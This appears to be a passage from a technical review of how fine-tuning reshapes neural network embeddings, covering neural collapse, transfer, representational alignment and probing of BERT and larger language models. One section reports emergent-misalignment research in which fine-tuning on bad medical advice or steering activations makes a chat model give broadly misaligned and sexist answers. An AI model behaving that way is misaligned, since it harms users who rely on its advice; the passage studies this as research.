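Hui and colleagues start with a limiting case in which a classifier is trained to sort ten types of image into two groups, animals and objects. If every new image were embedded at one of two points, a second classifier using those embeddings could not exceed 20% accuracy on the original ten types, because it could get at most one type right per point.

Real networks do not go that far. Hui and colleagues found that V fell close to zero on the training images in many settings, but never on test images. They also trained a network to separate odd from even digits, saved checkpoints during training, and fine-tuned each one to recognise all ten digits. They repeated this with photographs, training on two groups and then fine-tuning on the eight classes within them. Checkpoints with more collapse on the training data reached lower accuracy after fine-tuning.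 Those checkpoints had also trained for longer, so other effects of long training may explain the difference. Fine-tuning could also change the whole network, so the results measure how useful the weights were as a starting point, which is a looser test than a refitted probe.

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, reached a more favourable conclusion. For each pair of classes, they divide the average of the two variances by the squared distance between the centroids. This ratio equals 1/S², where S is Henry's separation. They prove that if the ratio is small for the training classes, it should also be small for new classes, under two main conditions: the new classes come from the same distribution as the training classes, and there are many training classes. The gap in this ratio between training and new classes shrinks roughly as one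 over the square root of the number of training classes, provided the network keeps the centroids apart.

Tight clusters then make new classes easy to learn from a few examples. For two new classes with n examples each, a nearest-centroid classifier has an error of at most 16V(1 + 1/n), where V is now the pairwise quantity. If V = 0.01 and n = 5, the bound is 19%, so it is informative only when the clusters are very tight.

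Galanti and colleagues trained networks on 5 to 60 randomly chosen classes, then fitted a linear classifier to the frozen embeddings of new classes. When they trained on more classes, the training classes collapsed less, but the new classes formed tighter clusters and the classifier became more accurate on them. On most datasets, the new classes remained far more spread out than the training classes. Hui and colleagues object that this is not collapse on new data, which by their definition must occur as training continues on a fixed training set.

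The two groups also tested different tasks. Hui and colleagues split the training classes into finer ones, so the new task depended on the variation that collapse removes. Galanti and colleagues added new classes alongside the old ones. The number of classes matters because k centroids span at most k − 1 dimensions, so full collapse leaves one dimension with two classes and up to 59 with 60.

The choice of classes also affects which concepts the embedding retains. If the labels distinguish long-haired from short-haired cats, coat length helps to predict them, and an embedding that encodes coat length can probably separate unfamiliar dog breeds as well. Camera angle doesn't help to separate any of these classes, and adding more breeds would not change that. A wide range of labels therefore protects bystander concepts that vary between the labelled classes, but does little to protect those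 that vary only within them.

### Higher accuracy with less transferable features

Like long training, the choice of loss function can tighten the classes. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, using nine losses on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks with each loss, then fitted linear classifiers on the frozen embeddings for eight other image datasets. They also measured class separation, which is one minus the ratio of the average cosine distance within classes to the average cosine distance overall. It equals 1 under full collapse.

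The table gives their results for five of the losses. Softmax cross-entropy is the standard classification loss. The cars and pets columns report the accuracy of linear classifiers on frozen embeddings, and the last column reports the average over all eight datasets after the whole network was fine-tuned.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars | Pets | Fine-tuned average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
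| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 92.0% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 92.5% | 86.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.1% | 85.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 84.7% | 85.6% |

Accuracy on ImageNet, the target task, did not indicate what else the embeddings trained with these losses encoded. Sigmoid cross-entropy and cosine softmax tie on ImageNet but differ by almost 20 points on cars. Across the nine losses, greater class separation correlated with worse transfer (rank correlation −0.93). Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature of cosine softmax, a constant that scales the scores. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6% but lowered accuracy on cars from 38.6% to 25.7%.

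Performance fell least on Pets, probably because 25 of the dataset's 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that the embeddings overfit to the training classes rather than the training images. Networks with greater class separation did better at relearning the ImageNet classes from a limited set of new images.

Full fine-tuning removed most of the differences. On cars, cosine softmax and softmax cross-entropy both reached 91.3%. The networks differed mainly in their last few layers, which change a lot in fine-tuning, so the earlier layers may have kept information that the last one discarded. But the networks could also have relearned some of the features from the new labels used in fine-tuning. A low score on the last layer is therefore weak evidence that a concept has disappeared from the whole network.

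### Class collapse in contrastive training

Cross-entropy is unaffected by differences between breeds as long as the class scores stay the same. Supervised contrastive learning penalises such differences directly, because it pulls together the embeddings of any two examples with the same label. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) reports that this loss matched cross-entropy when the networks were fine-tuned on 12 image datasets. As with the ImageNet losses, full fine-tuning may have hidden differences in the original embeddings.

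In *Perfectly Balanced*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) studied transfer from coarse labels to finer ones. They use the term class collapse for when all points in a class have the same embedding. They added a loss that spreads out the examples within each class and an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input. Together, these improved coarse-to-fine transfer by 11.1 points across five datasets.

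Fine-tuning is often short, so it matters when during training information is lost. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. They trained the network with only the 20 group labels, then used linear probes to test whether its embeddings still separated the 100 classes. Probe accuracy on the 100 classes rose for about 200 epochs (passes through the data), then fell to a final 26.11%, while accuracy on the 20 groups never declined. If the embeddings of each group had collapsed to a single point, the probe could have identified at most one class per group, for an accuracy of at most 20%.

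Xue and colleagues attribute the decline to the optimiser as well as the loss. They prove that, in a linear model, many solutions minimise the supervised contrastive loss, and that some of these keep the subclasses readable in new data but the one with the smallest weights does not. They conjecture that gradient descent tends towards such simple solutions, but have not proved it for this loss.

Combining the supervised loss with an unsupervised one, which matches only altered copies of the same image, raised the CIFAR-100 figure to 41.37%. But unsupervised training can also suppress features. When Xue and colleagues made images of handwritten digits easy to tell apart by adding an artificial signal, unsupervised training encoded the digits poorly, with 61.21% accuracy compared with 79.37% for the combined loss. Labels are thus one of several causes of suppression, and they can also preserve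 a feature that training would otherwise neglect in favor of an easier one.

A later test found much less harm from label supervision. In *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) derived how much weight the unsupervised loss needs to prevent collapse, then trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes with different weights. Linear probes on 11 other datasets averaged 68.00% accuracy with the supervised loss alone, 69.06% with an equal mix and 63.06% with the unsupervised loss alone. The supervised network did better than the unsupervised one even though it had almost no variance within classes.

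Two details may explain why collapse did so little harm here. Lee and colleagues measured variance at the output of a small extra network, which they removed before fitting the probes, so the embeddings they tested may have been less collapsed. The number of training classes may also matter, consistent with Galanti's experiments. When Lee and colleagues trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, the fully collapsed network had the lowest accuracy.

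### From random weights to pretrained models

In most of these experiments, researchers trained networks from random weights, so they knew everything the networks had learned from. They could hold the images fixed, change only the labels or the loss, and attribute the differences in the embeddings to that change. With a pretrained model, the outcome also depends on pretraining data that may be unknown.

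But a network with random weights has no learned concepts to forget. Hermann and Lampinen's baseline measures how much of a feature survives random transformations, whereas a pretrained model may have built the same feature over many layers. If a probe for texture fails after training from scratch, the network may never have learned to encode texture well. For the same probe to fail after fine-tuning, the training would have to break an encoding that already worked. Training from scratch also provides no meaningful earlier direction to compare with, so these results are not evidence about direction change or readout misalignment.

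The length of training is another difference. The decline that Xue and colleagues observed began only after about 200 epochs, and neural collapse begins after the training error has reached zero. A fine-tuning run of a few epochs may end long before either point. It may also end before the embeddings drift, since in Luo and colleagues' language models they drifted long after the outputs had changed.

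Starting from a pretrained embedding could also change which concepts survive fine-tuning. If Hermann and Lampinen's ranking carries over, fine-tuning should rely on whichever predictive concept is easiest to read from the pretrained embedding. This could be a complex concept rather than a simple property of the input such as colour, because pretraining can make complex concepts linearly readable. In that case, the ranking could not be determined from an untrained network.

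Fine-tuning tasks also differ in how closely they resemble these experiments. A sentiment classifier with two labels is close to the narrow tasks of Hui and colleagues, so prolonged training could plausibly compress everything except sentiment. The argument about the number and choice of classes implies that fine-tuning a language model on demonstrations should preserve more, because it involves far more classes and predicting the next word draws on grammar, topic and tone. These are extrapolations from image networks, and testing them requires measuring the same concepts in a pretrained model before and after fine-tuning, as studies of concept forgetting in image models do.

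## Before-and-after geometry: how clusters and concept directions move

A pretrained model already encodes many concepts, so researchers can measure each one before fine-tuning and again afterwards. They need only the two models and a set of labelled inputs:

1. Choose inputs that played no part in the fine-tuning, some with the bystander concept and some without, and make the target concept equally common in both groups.
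2. Embed every input in both models, at the same layer.
3. Compute the centroids of the two groups in the base model, μ₊ and μ₋, and in the fine-tuned model, μ₊′ and μ₋′.
4. Report the cluster displacements, ‖μ₊′ − μ₊‖ and ‖μ₋′ − μ₋‖.
5. Report the cosine between the old concept direction u and the new one u′.
6. Report the separation S in each model, which is the distance between the centroids relative to the spread within the groups.

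These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose the two centroids start at (3, 1) and (3, −1), and each coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The concept direction is then (0, 1).

| Change | Displacements | Cosine of old and new direction | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 1 | 2.83 |
| Everything shifts by (2, 0) | 2 and 2 | 1 | 2.83 |
| Everything doubles in length, noise included | 3.16 and 3.16 | 1 | 2.83 |
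| Everything turns 40° about the origin | 2.16 and 2.16 | 0.77 | 2.83 |
| First centroid moves to (5, 1) | 2 and 0 | 0.71 | 4.00 |
| First centroid moves to (3, −0.5) | 1.5 and 0 | 1 | 0.71 |

Only the last of the five changes makes the concept harder to read, and it has the smallest displacement, so displacement alone is a poor measure of harm.

Raw distances are no better, because fine-tuning can spread out the whole space. *ChEmbed* (2025) adapted a text-embedding model to chemistry papers. The average cosine between pairs of passages fell from 0.570 to 0.030 for chemistry, and from 0.517 to 0.163 for encyclopedic text, which the training did not target. For embeddings scaled to length one, this average is roughly the squared length of their mean. The encyclopedic passages had therefore lost most of a component they all shared, and their variance around the mean had risen from about 0.48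 to 0.84. Distances between encyclopedic topics probably grew too, but the topics would not be easier to tell apart if the spread within them grew as much.

### Removing a global rotation

Rotating the whole space turns nearly every concept direction but leaves all distances unchanged. If a and b are embeddings written as rows, and Q is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), then ‖aQ − bQ‖ = ‖(a − b)Q‖ = ‖a − b‖. The cosine between a direction u and its rotated copy uQ can still take any value. For a random rotation in 1,000 dimensions, its absolute value is typically around 0.03.

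Orthogonal Procrustes alignment estimates such a rotation and removes it. Let row i of X be the base model's embedding of input i, and row i of Y the fine-tuned model's embedding of the same input, with each model's mean embedding subtracted. The method finds the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises ‖XQ − Y‖. The solution is Q = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. Researchers can then compare uQ, rather than u, with the new direction u′. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), which aligns Sinhala word embeddings from different centuries, reports the size of each rotation, ‖Q − I‖, where I is the identity matrix, and the squared residual, ‖XQ − Y‖². For fine-tuning, the residual is more interesting because it measures the change that remains after the rotation.

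The effect can be large when two models have no common origin. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares language models trained separately on different languages. Retrieval across languages succeeded 0.2% of the time with raw coordinates and 88.7% after one Procrustes rotation. A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so its axes should drift much less.

*Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts Procrustes, which preserves angles and relative distances, with an unconstrained linear map, which can also stretch and shear the space. The unconstrained map would fit better but could hide damage. If fine-tuning had shrunk an unrelated concept to a tenth of its size, this map could stretch it back, and the concept would look intact.

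*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists three requirements for Procrustes alignment: equal dimensions, paired inputs and a linear relation between the spaces. A base model and its fine-tuned version normally meet the first two, but the third can fail. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves that an orthogonal map can closely align two models if dot products are approximately preserved between them, so a large residual after the best alignment means that fine-tuning has changed the dot products. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) classifies the effect of supervised fine-tuning on a model's global geometry as anisotropic distortion, meaning that some directions stretch more than others, and the effect of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as isometric, or distance-preserving. A single rotation may therefore account for only part of the change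 that supervised fine-tuning causes.

Alignment also changes what the cosine measures. Suppose fine-tuning rotates most of the space by 30° but one unrelated concept by 50° in the same plane. The raw cosine for that concept is 0.64 and the aligned cosine is 0.94. A concept that did not move would have a raw cosine of 1 and an aligned cosine of 0.87. The raw value is more relevant to frozen probes and other readouts that still use the old coordinates. The aligned value describes how the concept has moved relative to everything else, so a study of selective disruption needs both.

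The rotation should be fitted on many inputs, separate from those used to measure the concept. A rotation in 1,000 dimensions has 499,500 free angles, so with far fewer inputs than dimensions, it can bring even unrelated sets of random points close together. The alignment would then hide real changes. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures the similarity of whole spaces, is also unaffected by rotations but doesn't give a direction for an individual concept.

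### How much apparent movement is noise

A concept direction is estimated from a finite sample, and small errors in each dimension add up. Suppose embeddings have 1,000 dimensions, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the two groups' true centroids are 1 apart. With 100 examples per group, the error variance per coordinate is 0.1²/100 = 0.0001 for each centroid and 0.0002 for the difference between them. Over 1,000 coordinates, the error in the difference has a squared length of about 0.2.

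If we estimate the direction twice from separate examples, the two estimates have only the true difference in common, so their dot product is about 1, while each has a squared length of about 1.2. Their cosine is therefore about 1/1.2, or 0.83, and a direction that has not moved would appear to have turned by about 34°.

In general, the expected cosine is approximately

1 / (1 + 2dσ²/(nL²)),

for d dimensions, a noise level of σ, n examples per group and a true distance of L. In the example, 25 examples per group would give a cosine of 0.56, and 1,000 would give 0.98. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves a closely related result: if the examples of the concept are fixed, the variance of the difference of means falls in proportion to 1/N as the number N of comparison examples grows.

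Real embeddings can be about this noisy. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that, on most datasets, a difference vector from 100 pairs of activations had a cosine above 0.9 with a reference vector from 500 pairs. Two vectors from independent samples of 100 pairs each would agree less well. A cosine of 0.9 with the reference implies a cosine of about 0.76 between them if the 100 pairs were part of the 500, or 0.84 if they were not.

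Using the same inputs in both models only partly solves the problem. If fine-tuning changed nothing, the errors would be identical and the cosine would be exactly 1. But shared errors can also conceal a real change. If the concept direction in the example turned by 90° while the noise stayed the same, the measured cosine would be 0.2/1.2, or 0.17, when it should be 0. A cleaner comparison splits the inputs into halves A and B, and computes

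cos(old A, new B) / √[cos(old A, old B) · cos(new A, new B)].

The numerator compares the two models without shared errors, and the denominator corrects for the noise in each, so an unchanged direction scores about 1.

Noise also inflates distances. *Representational models*, a neuroscience paper, explains that errors in the two centroids get squared and summed, so the estimated distance is too large on average. In the example, the squared distance comes out at about 1.2 instead of 1. If the concept had vanished, the measured centroids would still be about 0.45 apart. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes how to correct this by estimating the difference vector in two independent parts of the data and taking the dot product of the two estimates, whose errors are independent and cancel on average.

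A concept can be easy to read even when its direction is noisy. In the example, the two groups lie ten standard deviations apart along the true direction, so a classifier would almost never make a mistake. Yet S is only 0.32, because it counts the spread in all 1,000 coordinates. Also reporting the spread along the concept direction would keep readers from wrongly concluding that the groups overlap.

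### Label clusters and dominant directions in BERT

Early evidence about how clusters move came from BERT. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) fine-tuned five models with 4 to 110 million parameters on tasks such as part-of-speech tagging. They grouped each label's embeddings into non-overlapping clusters, then measured the gap between clusters with a maximum-margin classifier.

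In the last layer of the largest model, fine-tuning increased every label's distance to its nearest neighbour, even though the labels were already linearly separable. The clusters moved in different directions and by different amounts, so neither a common shift nor uniform scaling can explain the change. In the lower layers, the centroids of the part-of-speech labels moved much less and along similar paths. A shift shared by all clusters preserves the differences between them, so fine-tuning probably disrupted the concepts encoded in those layers less.

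Zhou and Srikumar also computed the distances between all pairs of labels before and after fine-tuning, then correlated the two sets. The correlation stayed above 0.5 even in the higher layers, and they conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the original arrangement. That seems generous, because at a correlation of 0.5 the old distances account for only a quarter of the variance in the new ones.

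Their most direct test of a concept that fine-tuning did not target used prepositions. They fine-tuned the largest model on one task at a time, then measured how well its last layer separated 40 labels for a preposition's function. The accuracy column gives the accuracy of a small neural network that they trained from scratch on each set of embeddings.

| Fine-tuned on | Labels farther from nearest neighbour | Labels closer to it | Average change in distance | Accuracy on preposition function |
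|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 87.75% |
| Preposition function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.58% |
| Preposition role | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.53% |
| Part of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.24% |

Part-of-speech training shrank all 40 gaps, and a refitted nonlinear probe lost 4.5 points, so the bystander concept seems to have weakened rather than rotated. However, Zhou and Srikumar chose the task because it conflicts with that concept. Part-of-speech tagging puts all prepositions in one class, so prepositions with different functions get the same label. The result confirms that fine-tuning a pretrained model can suppress differences within a class, but it doesn't establish what happens to concepts that don't have this relation to the labels.

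Zhou and Srikumar also used a smaller BERT model to compare the distances between labels in the training set with those in the test set. For part-of-speech tagging, the correlation between the two sets of distances fell from 0.96 before fine-tuning to 0.72 afterwards, and for preposition function it fell from 0.82 to 0.44. Geometry measured on the training examples would therefore have been a poor guide to the geometry of new ones, which is a reason to use held-out inputs.

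Fine-tuning also changes how the directions with the most variance affect performance. In *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) fine-tuned BERT and its successor RoBERTa to rate how similar two sentences are, and scored them by rank correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100. Removing the 12 directions with the most variance from pretrained BERT raised its score from 54.1 to 69.2, so those directions had mostly hurt performance. After fine-tuning, removing the top 12 directions lowered the score from 84.4 to 82.1. RoBERTa showed the same pattern.

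Rajaee and Pilehvar conclude that fine-tuning concentrates knowledge of the task in a few dominant directions. The fine-tuned BERT still scored 82.9 after they removed the 700 least dominant of its 768 directions, which supports this. But removing the 12 most dominant lowered the score by only about two points, so the remaining directions must have held much of the same information.

A task that needs only a small part of the embedding space could leave unrelated concepts intact in the rest. But distances and cosines between whole embeddings mostly reflect the dominant directions, so they can change a great deal even when a minor concept has not. Word frequency may be an example. Plots of the pretrained embeddings showed words grouped by frequency, but plots of the fine-tuned embeddings did not. Rajaee and Pilehvar did not fit a probe for frequency, which might still have detected it despite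 the larger variation added by the task.

### Fewer clusters in larger language models

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) extended these measurements to much larger models in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, for which they trained more than 1,000 models. For the geometric analysis, they fine-tuned ten base models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters separately on each of ten datasets, using 1,000 examples per dataset. The datasets covered general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks. They then passed the same 9,974 prompts through the 10 base models and 100 fine-tuned models and recorded the embedding of the last prompt token at every layer.

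Fine-tuning reduced the number of clusters, counted as statistically significant peaks in the density of the embeddings. It also raised the embeddings' estimated intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface on which they lie. This increase appeared in every model family except Yi1.5-9B and started about 60% of the way through the network.

Harada and colleagues interpret this as small clusters merging into fewer large ones, each of which spreads out along more directions. That is quite different from neural collapse, and it fits the expectation that training on demonstrations compresses an embedding less than training on a few labels does. However, the two findings are not independent, because the clustering method uses the estimated dimension to calculate density. The plotted estimates also cover all prompts at a given layer, so they are weak evidence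 that each cluster gained dimensions.

A higher dimension does not guarantee that existing distinctions survive. Harada and colleagues measured the share of each prompt's 300 nearest neighbours that came from the same dataset, using the last layer of one model, OLMo-7B. Fine-tuning on MathInstruct, a mathematics dataset, lowered this share for every dataset except the two mathematical ones. Fine-tuning on Magicoder, a coding dataset, or on either of two sets of older language tasks also lowered it for datasets other than the one used for training.

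The bystander concept here is a prompt's source, which combines differences in topic, format and length. Harada and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models unlearn other material through this blurring, but they did not test whether a refitted probe could still identify the source. Neighbourhoods can become more mixed just because other variation has grown, which is plausible here because intrinsic dimension rose.

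### Symptom structure in Reddit communities

Fine-tuning can also strengthen a structure that isn't encoded in the labels. Zhu, Duan and Li (2026), in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, studied posts from 28 Reddit communities. Seventeen concerned mental health topics, such as depression, ADHD and alcoholism, and 11 were controls, such as fitness and legal advice. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 embedding models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, to predict which community a post came from, and accuracy reached about 83% and 87%. The labels were just community names and didn't indicate which communities shared symptoms.

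Zhu and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to test whether the embeddings reflected symptoms. RSA takes the distance between every pair of centroids, does the same for an external reference, and correlates the two sets of distances. *Representational geometry*, another neuroscience paper, explains that because RSA compares distances rather than coordinates, the two systems need no shared axes and don't have to be rotated into alignment first. Zhu and colleagues used the cosine distance between community centroids and Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances.

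The reference was a table of 14 symptoms, such as low mood, fatigue and sleep disturbance. Two annotators used each community's own description and standard psychiatric frameworks to mark which symptoms were characteristic of it, and they agreed on 94% of the entries. The distance between two communities is the number of symptoms that only one of them has, divided by the number that either has. The anxiety community has five symptoms and the ADHD community has four of those five, so their distance is 1/5, or 0.2. Addiction and alcoholism have identical profiles, so their distance is 0.

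The 11 control communities have no symptoms by definition, so across all 28 communities the symptom reference correlates at 0.71 with a split between mental-health communities and controls. A model could score well by encoding only that split, so Zhu and colleagues treat the result for the 17 mental-health communities as primary. They also compared the embeddings with four other references: emotional tone (valence, arousal and dominance), writing style, word categories for emotion and social life from LIWC, a standard dictionary, and topics.

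| Reference for the distances between communities | 0.6B, before | 0.6B, after | 4B, before | 4B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms, 17 mental-health communities | 0.541 | 0.712 | 0.628 | 0.763 |
| Symptoms, all 28 communities | 0.703 | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.789 |
| Symptoms, all 28, controlling for the mental-health split | 0.567 | 0.651 | 0.609 | 0.682 |
| Emotional tone | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
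| Writing style | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Emotion and social words | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Topics | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The correlation with symptoms rose in every comparison, most of all within the mental-health communities. For the smaller model, the 95% interval in those communities rose from 0.404–0.658 to 0.617–0.791. These intervals account only for the choice of posts, not for variation between training runs or in the choice of communities. Zhu and colleagues do not say whether the posts they analysed were in the training data.

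Symptoms were not labelled, but each community has a single symptom profile, so symptoms vary only between the labelled classes. Training on the labels should therefore make the embeddings reflect symptoms more strongly. Very long training might reverse this gain, because full neural collapse makes all class centroids equally far apart, leaving no ranking of distances to correlate with symptoms.

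The declines in the other four rows are weaker evidence. Most are only 0.02 or 0.03, and the study gives no intervals for them. The largest, for emotional tone, started from a weak correlation. The topic reference may also have changed between the two measurements, because Zhu and colleagues fitted a separate topic model for each version of the embeddings.

Even a reliable decline could occur without the embeddings losing any information about style or emotion. Suppose the squared distance between two communities is the sum of a symptom part and a style part, which are independent and have equal variance. The squared distances then correlate at 0.71 with the style part. If training doubles the symptom part and leaves the style part unchanged, that correlation falls to 0.45. RSA on centroids also ignores variation within a community, so the embeddings could keep or lose information about the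 style of individual posts without changing the distances between community averages.

### What a named direction contains

Measuring a bystander concept's direction is useful only if the direction represents that concept. Research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it misbehave much more broadly, shows that a direction's label can be misleading. Ed and Anna, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice. They computed a general misalignment direction by subtracting the mean activation for well-behaved answers from the mean for misaligned ones. They then repeated the calculation with only the answers that touched on gender, medicine or finance.

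Each narrow direction seemed to match its name. When Ed and Anna added the gender direction to the original chat model's activations, for instance, all of the model's misaligned answers were sexist. But the narrow directions had cosines of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general one, so the general direction accounted for 42 to 90% of their squared length. Ed and Anna warn that each narrow direction may combine general misalignment with an ordinary concept such as gender, so they have not necessarily found a "sexism" vector. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) similarly warns that its own misalignment direction, computed from 50 pairs of answers, may also encode differences in content or style.

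A low cosine can also mislead, because two nearly perpendicular directions can have partly overlapping effects. Ed and Anna also trained a minimal adapter that causes misalignment by adding a single vector to the activations. This vector had a cosine of only 0.04 with the difference of means at the same layer, yet adding either one made the model misbehave. The changes they caused in later layers had a cosine of 0.42.

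When a direction mixes several concepts, a before-and-after comparison can attribute a change to the wrong one. Suppose a direction labelled "sexism" consists of 0.8 times a general misalignment direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction specific to gender. If fine-tuning turns the general part by 90° and leaves the gender part alone, the cosine between the old and new "sexism" directions is 0.36. If it turns only the gender part by 90°, the cosine is 0.64. The "sexism" direction therefore changes more when its gender-specific part stays fixed.

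## Probing studies: whether other concepts can still be read out

To test whether an unrelated concept, such as each word's part of speech, can still be read out after fine-tuning, researchers usually train a separate classifier, called a probe, on each layer of the base and fine-tuned models and compare the probes' accuracy on new text. Comparing every layer matters because a concept can become harder to read from the last layer but remain readable a few layers earlier.

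### Baselines and repeated runs

A probe can score well even on an untrained network. Merchant and colleagues trained probes to identify parts of speech and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall. The probes scored 97.5 on pretrained BERT, 83.9 on BERT with random weights, and 88.5 on BERT's input layer, which encodes each word without its context. Pretraining added 13.6 points over random weights, so a fine-tuned model that loses 1.5 points has lost about 11% of that gain.

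A flexible probe can also succeed by memorising words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech that it keeps in every sentence. The same type of probe learns to predict these labels, which it can only do by memorising which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On embeddings from ELMo, a language model older than BERT, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5.

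Ranking layers by selectivity can reverse their ranking by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps the probe even without grammatical information. Similarly, if fine-tuning made word identity harder to read, a part-of-speech probe might lose accuracy even though the embeddings encoded grammar as well as before.

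*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because random labels can create a trivial task that is unlike natural language and that a pure memoriser solves best. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on a control task. That result would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test had suggested the opposite. The control also has to match the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels by position in a chain of reasoning because position was the likely shortcut.

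Probing scores also vary by chance. Merchant and colleagues report variation of ±0.5 points between probing runs, ±0.7 between fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint, and ±1.0 between models pretrained separately. If these are standard deviations, averaging five fine-tuning runs would cut the uncertainty from 0.7 to about 0.3 points. A drop of half a point in a single run could easily be due to chance.

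### Small losses in BERT

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three tasks. In MNLI, the model classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In SQuAD, it finds the answer to a question in a passage. In dependency parsing, it identifies which word each word in a sentence depends on. They then trained edge probes, small neural networks that take the embeddings of the relevant words and predict a linguistic label. The table gives the F1 score for pretrained BERT and how much each other model's score differs from it.

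| Property | Pretrained BERT | Random weights | MNLI | SQuAD | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −13.61 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 |
| Phrase type | 84.35 | −12.88 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 95.45 | −18.19 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 |
| Named entities | 96.19 | −9.97 | −0.34 | −0.96 | −0.62 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 92.87 | −15.04 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 |
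| Coreference | 95.72 | −6.15 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 |
| Semantic proto-roles (such as acting on purpose) | 84.61 | −12.21 | −0.67 | −0.40 | −1.17 |
| Relations between entities | 79.50 | −40.53 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 |

Merchant and colleagues describe these changes as comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs and conclude that BERT did not catastrophically forget linguistic information. Their comparison fits the typical change, but 11 of the 24 changes are larger than 0.7 points and 21 are losses. Noise alone would be unlikely to produce so many losses, even allowing for the three models' shared baseline scores, so fine-tuning seems to have caused a small but real decline. No loss exceeds a fifth of the gap between pretrained and random weights.

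Their structural probes test whether the embeddings encode the shape of a sentence's parse tree. One probe learns a matrix B for which ‖B(emb(xᵢ) − emb(xⱼ))‖² matches the number of steps between words i and j in the tree. These probes did slightly worse after fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD, mainly on the last layer. They did better from layer 5 upwards after fine-tuning on parsing, as expected when the target concept is syntax.

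To find out where fine-tuning had changed the model, Merchant and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA), comparing the similarities between 5,000 tokens in the base model with those in the fine-tuned models. They pretrained BERT three times and averaged the results. Fine-tuning on MNLI changed the model least, and even the second-to-last layer had a similarity of 0.84 to the original. SQuAD left the first seven layers nearly intact and changed the later ones more. Parsing changed most of the network, from layer 4 or 5 onwards.

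Freezing the lower layers during fine-tuning gave consistent results. MNLI accuracy hardly fell unless the last two layers were also frozen, while SQuAD performance dropped significantly when three or fewer layers could change. Parsing performance fell even faster as more layers were frozen.

Fine-tuning also had a weaker effect on text unlike the training data. The embeddings of Wikipedia sentences stayed much closer to the originals than those of held-out examples from MNLI or SQuAD. This result comes from RSA, which measures how embeddings are arranged, not what a classifier can read from them. It still suggests that the edge probes may have missed larger losses on text that resembles the fine-tuning data, since most of them used text from OntoNotes, a separate annotated corpus.

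### Larger changes with other models and properties

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) found bigger changes when they tested different models and properties in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer. They trained linear probes to detect whether a sentence had been altered by swapping two adjacent words, replacing a noun or verb with another, or reversing the order of two clauses. For the sentence embedding, they tried both the embedding of the marker at the start of the input and the mean of all token embeddings.

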